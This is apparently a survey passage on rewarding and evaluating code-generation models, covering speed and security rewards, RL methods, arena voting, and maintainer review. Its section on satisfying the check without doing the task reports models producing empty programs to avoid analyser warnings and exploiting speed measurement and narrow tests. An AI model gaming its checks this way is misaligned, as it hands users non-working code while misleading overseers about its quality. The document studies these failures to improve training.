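*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* uses processor instructions for its reward. The researchers say that nobody can usually identify the fastest program for a task, so they compare each program with others that the model has just written. For a program that executes N instructions, let C = −log N. If C_min and C_max are the lowest and highest values among the correct programs in the group, a correct program earns

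$$R = 1 + (C - C_{\min}) \cdot \frac{\min(1,\; C_{\max} - C_{\min})}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}$$

Suppose three correct programs execute 4 million, 2 million and 1 million instructions. A reward based on the natural logarithm of the instruction count gives them 1, 1.5 and 2. Each halving of the count adds the same amount to the reward, so a single very slow program doesn't hide the differences between the others. A program that fails a test gets 0, and one with a missing function or the wrong format gets a negative reward.

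The table shows the model's scores for speed on two benchmarks, where higher is better.

| Training | EvalPerf | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| SFT on the fastest correct programs | 77.9 | 66.4 |
| DPO | 87.6 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| RLOO | 82.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 88.8 | 79.0 |

SFT made the model's code slower on Mercury, even though each training example was the fastest program available. The researchers suggest that on hard problems the original model's few correct programs mostly used brute force, so the fastest of them was still slow. DPO had the same limitation and scored below the original model on Mercury.

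These results support part of Yin and colleagues' reasoning, namely that imitation can't take a model beyond its examples when better programs exist. They also suggest that training on fixed pairs doesn't overcome this limit on hard problems. Both methods that improved on the original model's speed on those problems generated and measured new programs during training.

GRPO initially increased speed faster than RLOO, but its correctness declined after five to ten rounds. The formula for the advantage may explain this. If three correct programs earn 1.00 and a fourth earns 1.01, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. It would get the same advantage if it were the only correct program in the group, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny and possibly accidental difference in speed count as much as the difference between a correct program and an incorrect one.

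RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other programs and doesn't divide, so the fourth program's advantage is only 0.01. According to the extended version of *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, rounding the rewards made GRPO about as good as RLOO at maintaining correctness. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both the division and the averaging over each program's tokens. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) explains that this averaging had encouraged short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

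### Rewarding security

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO, using a reward based partly on their own program analyser. A program scores 1 for quality if the analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise. The reward combines this score with the share of tests passed, and code that doesn't run gets −1. They designed the analyser to miss as few problems as possible, accepting more false alarms.

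Their method beat SFT and several other approaches on database tasks at all three model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On a broader set of security tasks, it had the best combined score at the two larger sizes, but SFT did slightly better at the smallest. The evaluation used the same kind of analyser as the training, so part of the security gain may reflect what that analyser can detect.

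*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysers are poorly suited to providing rewards because they cover a fixed list of weaknesses, they are slow when each update involves thousands of programs, and many need code that compiles. The team instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect a named weakness. Averaged over four benchmarks, it found 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were correct. GPT-4.1 found 76%, with the same share of correct warnings.

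The 24,000 training tasks had no tests, so to keep the code working, the researchers compared each new program with the one the model would have written before training. A program got 2 points if the detector found it secure, and up to 1 more if its syntax tree was similar to the original's. It got another point if it was at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, and lost up to 2 if its length changed too much.

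These conditions discourage the model from deleting the vulnerable feature, but they don't show that the program works, because a one-character mistake would hardly change either measure. Still, the effective safety rate, which weights security by functional correctness, rose by about 10% compared with the untrained models.

### A weighted sum or a condition

The weighted sum in Robeyns and Aitchison's reward allows good quality to make up for failed tests. Suppose a model writes two functions that check a list for duplicates, both in the correct format. The first, `check_seen`, passes all ten tests but has one low-severity issue. The second only returns `len(items) > 1` and has no issues. It passes seven tests: the five lists with duplicates, an empty list and a list with one element.

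| Program | Format | Tests | Quality | Weighted sum | Quality counts only if all tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `check_seen` | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| `return len(items) > 1` | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives the wrong program a higher score. The last column uses a different rule, in which a program scores 1 plus its quality score if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so higher quality can't make up for a failed test. The speed reward in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* similarly gives correct programs at least 1 and incorrect ones at most 0.

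Early in training, the model may produce groups in which no program passes every test. Under this condition, those programs all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas a weighted sum would still reward the better attempts. This is a reason to train for correctness first, as that study does with DPO, and to add the reward for speed once the model solves most tasks. The condition is also only as reliable as the tests. The researchers found that inputs designed to reveal differences in speed improved efficiency but could reduce correctness, particularly where the tests covered too little.

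### When no single program is best

Of two correct programs, one may be faster and the other may use less memory. A program dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. A program is Pareto optimal if no other program dominates it.

On a long, shuffled list of different numbers, `check_pairs` needs almost no extra memory but is by far the slowest of the four. `check_set` is the fastest but needs the most memory, and `check_sorted` is in between on both. None of these three dominates another on speed and memory. `check_seen` needs as much memory as `check_set` and takes longer, so `check_set` dominates it on this list.

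A tool can't choose between the three until someone decides how much memory a second is worth. In a weighted sum, the weights express that decision, but some options can't be selected under any weights. If three programs score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two properties, the second is Pareto optimal, but no weights that add up to 1 will select it. Its total is always 0.4, while the better of the other two always gets at least 0.5.

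Pareto optimality isn't easier to check than the best value of a single property. Comparing four programs can show that one of them is dominated, but showing that a program is Pareto optimal requires ruling out every program that might dominate it.

The same idea applies to trained models. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* varied the share of DPO pairs that compared speed instead of correctness. The averages below are calculated from the paper's published scores on EvalPerf and Mercury.

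| Share of pairs about speed | Correctness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 78.0 |
| Half | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| All | 76.0 | 78.5 |

A developer could reasonably choose either of the first two models. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so training only for speed didn't produce the fastest code.

### Satisfying the check without doing the task

A model can earn a high reward in ways that the designers of the reward didn't intend. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the absence of warnings, the model learned to produce trivial outputs, such as empty programs, which had no faults but did nothing. To prevent this, they added tests to the reward.

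Even with tests, a model can get a high reward for speed without finding a better method. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* describes two examples but doesn't count how often they occurred. In one, the model exploited the way the researchers measured speed, and in the other, it exploited the narrow range of test inputs. Keeping repeated measurements separate and testing a wider range of inputs would address these two cases, but the researchers don't report the effect of either change.

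Some indirect figures exist for security. When Wu, Du and colleagues tested earlier methods for training models to write secure code, the effective safety rate often fell by 14% to 54%. Those methods had often improved security scores but produced less working code. The figures measure the total loss and don't distinguish models that exploited a check from models that became worse at programming.

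In the audits of SWE-bench, 7.8% to 31.5% of passing patches failed a stricter check, which is another indication of how much imperfect tests miss. Most of those patches were probably ordinary mistakes. But if the benchmark's tests had supplied a training reward, each patch would have received the full reward, and the model would have become more likely to write similar ones.

Better tests are therefore the most direct remedy. Liu, Yang and colleagues consider the quality of the training problems more important than their number. They warn that overly simple tests reward wrong programs and faulty tests penalise correct ones, and that both errors are more common in code than in mathematics. They trained on mathematics first, which made the later training on code more stable.

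It also helps to evaluate the model with something that played no part in its reward. Robeyns and Aitchison asked people to compare programs for this reason, and the result makes it unlikely that their Qwen model had only learned to raise its analyser scores without writing better code. But evaluators can judge only what they can see, and someone choosing the better-looking of two programs could easily miss that one works only on the tested inputs.

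## Judging code models by what people prefer

Robeyns and Aitchison used human comparisons to check one pair of models. Public voting sites, known as arenas, collect such comparisons for dozens of models.

### From votes to a ranking

A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It then fits the same Bradley-Terry model that reward models use, except that each score belongs to a language model instead of a program. Sites usually publish the scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a model that leads another by d points should win a share of

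$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the votes between them. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of their votes, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. Each lead is worth about 70 points, so A leads C by 141 points and should win 69% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. This assumes that one number describes each model. If A writes better websites and C writes better algorithms, the ranking can't show it.

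The site estimates the margin of error by drawing random samples from its votes, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores for each sample.

### Reading code, accepting it or running it

Early arenas showed voters only the text of two answers. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen et al., 2025) moved the vote into the code editor. Its free extension shows developers two suggestions for their own unfinished code. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and the keypress counts as a vote. The extension randomises the order and waits until both suggestions are ready, so that speed doesn't decide the result.

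In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, typically seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, so at most about one pair in 200 led to a vote. Users could ignore both suggestions and keep typing, and they did so more often when the suggestions arrived slowly.

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets voters run the code before choosing between two programs. The site executes both and displays the results, so a voter can click through two websites or play two games. Voters can also edit the code and run it again. The researchers collected 14,123 conversations in five months, some from 15 volunteer experts. They ranked ten models using 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code was run.

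Seeing the output also helped most of the language models that Zhuo and colleagues tested as judges. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human vote in 56.7% of cases without execution results and in 62.3% with them. The best judge reached 66.2%, while guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time.

*CodeArena* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar name but is a fixed benchmark. It uses 397 prompts, selected from real user queries and covering 44 programming languages, to measure how well models' answers match what people want. The paper evaluated more than 40 models and found differences from benchmarks that run tests, including a notable gap between the best open code models and proprietary ones.

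### Where votes and tests disagree

Chi and colleagues' ranking of models had a correlation of 0.62 with a ranking based on an older arena's votes on coding questions, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three test-based benchmarks. These figures are rough because each comparison covers at most ten models. With so few, a true correlation of about 0.6 could still produce a measured one of 0.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Algorithm design dominates many benchmarks but made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on algorithms with votes on front-end and back-end work, 31% of the win rates between models differed by more than 16.6 percentage points. When they compared Python with other languages, only 7% differed by that much.

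Qwen2.5-Coder 32B does better on tests than in votes. It did much worse than other specialised code models in Copilot Arena and was in the bottom group in BigCodeArena. But in *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), it solved 49.4% of the BigCodeBench tasks, while GPT-5 solved 46.5%. Voters on the largest arena rated GPT-5 higher than Qwen by 142 points, which corresponds to winning 69% of the votes between the two. Chi and colleagues suspect that small models have seen too many benchmark-style problems.

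### The standings in late 2026

The largest arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is now called Arena. Visitors can use it to build landing pages, dashboards, browser games and the like. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in late November. Its August and September issues include coding scores.

| Week in 2026 | Ranking | Leading models |
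|---|---|---|
| 27 July to 2 August | Web front ends | Claude Opus 5 (1705), Kimi K3 (1676) |
| 31 August to 6 September | Code | Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 1552), Claude Fable 5 (1551) |
| 16 to 22 November | Overall | Gemini 4 Carbon (1527), Gemini 4 Argon (1520), Gemini 4 Neon (1513) |

Scores from different rankings aren't comparable, and differences within the margin of error count as ties. The gaps at the top are small. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led seventh-placed Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points overall, so it should win about 53% of votes between the two. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had the same score as the new Fable 5.2 and had shared first place for code in September. Voters may no longer be able to tell the strongest models apart on the prompts they usually enter.

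### The case for votes and the case against

People can vote on work that has no tests. A test suite can check that a button responds, but not whether people like the page. The prompts come from users' own projects and ideas, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. In Copilot Arena, they span 103 programming languages. Chi and colleagues point out that users can vote for a suggestion that is slightly wrong but still useful, which would fail a test. Blind votes also show more directly than test scores which assistant developers would rather use.

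But people who vote on code overlook hidden faults, as they do in other human comparisons. Seven seconds may be enough to see whether a suggestion fits the surrounding code, but it isn't enough to find a missing permission check. Running the program reveals a broken menu but not a command injection. More time might not help, since the developers who compared programs for CodePrefBench saw no difference in most security pairs.

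Presentation also affects votes. Arena can adjust its ratings for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. In the coding ratings that Zhong and colleagues used, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 115 points before the adjustment and by 40 after it. This lowers Gemini's expected share of votes against Claude from 66% to 56%.

A ranking also can't show whether the leading model is any good. BigCodeArena lets voters answer "both bad", but its ranking counts that as a tie. Two models that failed at everything would get the same result as two that were equally excellent.

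### Making a matter of taste checkable

A preference can become checkable once the user states it. Zhong and colleagues started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a static analyser for Python, and narrowed them to 30 instructions, adding a few about documentation outside the code. Each instruction has a verifier, a short program that returns pass or fail. They dropped most instructions that a fairly strong model already followed over 90% of the time.

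One instruction limits each function to two branches, counting every loop and condition. `check_pairs` fails because it has two loops and an `if`. `check_sorted` and `check_seen` have two branches each and `check_set` has none, so all three pass. Readers could disagree about whether `check_pairs` is too complicated, but with a stated limit the user can check whether it complies. As with other limits on complexity, a model could get around this one by moving a loop into a helper function.

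The researchers added five instructions to each of 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,055 from LiveCodeBench. A language model chose instructions that suited the task and didn't contradict each other. The 31 models under test received the instructions either all at once or one at a time, revising their code after each. (Seven models failed to complete too many LiveCodeBench answers, so those results cover 24.)

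When the models got all five instructions at once, they solved an average of 5.85% fewer tasks on BigCodeBench and 6.61% fewer on LiveCodeBench. These are relative reductions, so a model that had solved 48% of the BigCodeBench tasks would solve about 45%. With one instruction at a time, the average reductions were about 9% and 10%.

Zhong and colleagues write that correctness fell for all models, but their detailed results include exceptions. With all five instructions at once, Claude 4 Opus solved 2% more BigCodeBench tasks than before, and GPT-4o mini solved 13% more LiveCodeBench tasks. The tests themselves may also have caused a few of the failures. One instruction replaces Python's built-in `open` function with a newer library, and the researchers warn that tests that simulate `open` can then reject working code. Instructions about libraries were rare, so this can't explain much of the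 drop.

Following several instructions at once was harder than following one. Claude 4 Opus followed 85.6% of the individual instructions on BigCodeBench but all five in only 46.75% of tasks, which was the best result for instructions given together. If it had an independent 85.6% chance of following each instruction, it would be expected to follow all five in almost the same share of tasks, 46%.

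### Do voters reward following instructions?

To see whether these measurements relate to people's preferences, Zhong and colleagues compared them with Arena's coding ratings from September 2025, which were based on more than 800,000 votes. They combined each model's correctness score with its success rate on a single instruction, using different weights. The table shows the correlations with the style-adjusted ratings, calculated from the published scores of the models that had such a rating.

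| Tasks | Models | Correctness alone | Instruction following alone | 60% correctness, 40% instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 30 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| LiveCodeBench | 23 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

On BigCodeBench, which is closer to everyday programming, the combination accounts for about 57% of the variation in ratings, compared with 43% for correctness alone. On LiveCodeBench's contest problems, instruction following adds almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the combination clearly beats either measure in every case, but an increase from 0.79 to 0.80 doesn't support that. They also chose the best weights using the same models they report results for, which makes the combination look slightly better than it would on new models. When they correlated the rankings instead, the best weight for instruction following on BigCodeBench rose to 70%.

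The correlation doesn't show why Arena voters prefer these models. The voters hadn't given the 30 instructions, so they may like the tidier code that such models write, or newer models may be better at everything, including following instructions. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people compare two correct programs, only one of which follows an instruction they gave.

### What maintainers would merge

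Arena voters don't have to maintain the code they choose. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead asked people who maintain software projects whether they would accept a model's changes. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing who wrote each patch. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

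The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. They would have merged only 68% of these, so METR measured the models against that figure. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the model-written patches that passed the tests. With only 47 patches behind the 68% figure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty.

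The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke other code.
- The patch didn't solve the reported problem.

Only the first is about how the code is written. The others are behavioural faults that the tests missed, as in the audits of SWE-bench described earlier. The mix changed between models. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

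Tests can be too strict because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, as OpenAI notes. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Human developers usually get comments and revise their work, while the models had one attempt, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. In an earlier study, from 2025, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines in the earlier study and about 17 in the newer one.

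### Later reverts as evidence

A reviewer predicts whether code will cause trouble, and later events can show whether it did. One sign of trouble is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. The chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

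Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage.

The share of reverts is a weak measure because it can fall while the number of reverts rises. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by 1.8. The share also doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the reverted code. Most importantly, it leaves out problems that nobody has noticed.

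At the company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A merge therefore became weaker evidence that a person had examined the code and approved of it.

This also happens outside that one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI continued to receive human review, while the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and automated agents did much of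 the reviewing for the rest.

Reverts would be better evidence if researchers linked each one to the change it undoes and recorded who had reviewed that change. Researchers would also need to wait long enough for problems that surface late, such as security holes, to appear. Even then, code that is hard to maintain may slow developers down without anyone reverting it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
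|---|---|---|
| Tests | Behaviour on selected inputs | Faults on other inputs, and how the code reads |
| Metrics and analysers | Quantities and patterns that a tool can detect | Faults without a rule, and whether the number matters to anyone |
| Votes | Which of two answers people like better after a short look or trial | Hidden faults, later maintenance, and whether either answer is good |
| Expert review | Whether someone who knows the project would accept the code | Faults the expert overlooks, and differences between experts |
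| Later use | Whether people keep, repair or undo the code | Problems nobody has noticed, and the reason for each change |

These methods work best in combination. METR had maintainers mainly review patches that had already passed the tests, so they spent little time on code that a tool could reject. Votes are more useful where no tests exist or where appearance matters, as with a web page. Even a large majority of votes is poor evidence that a program handling private data is safe, and an attempted attack would reveal more.
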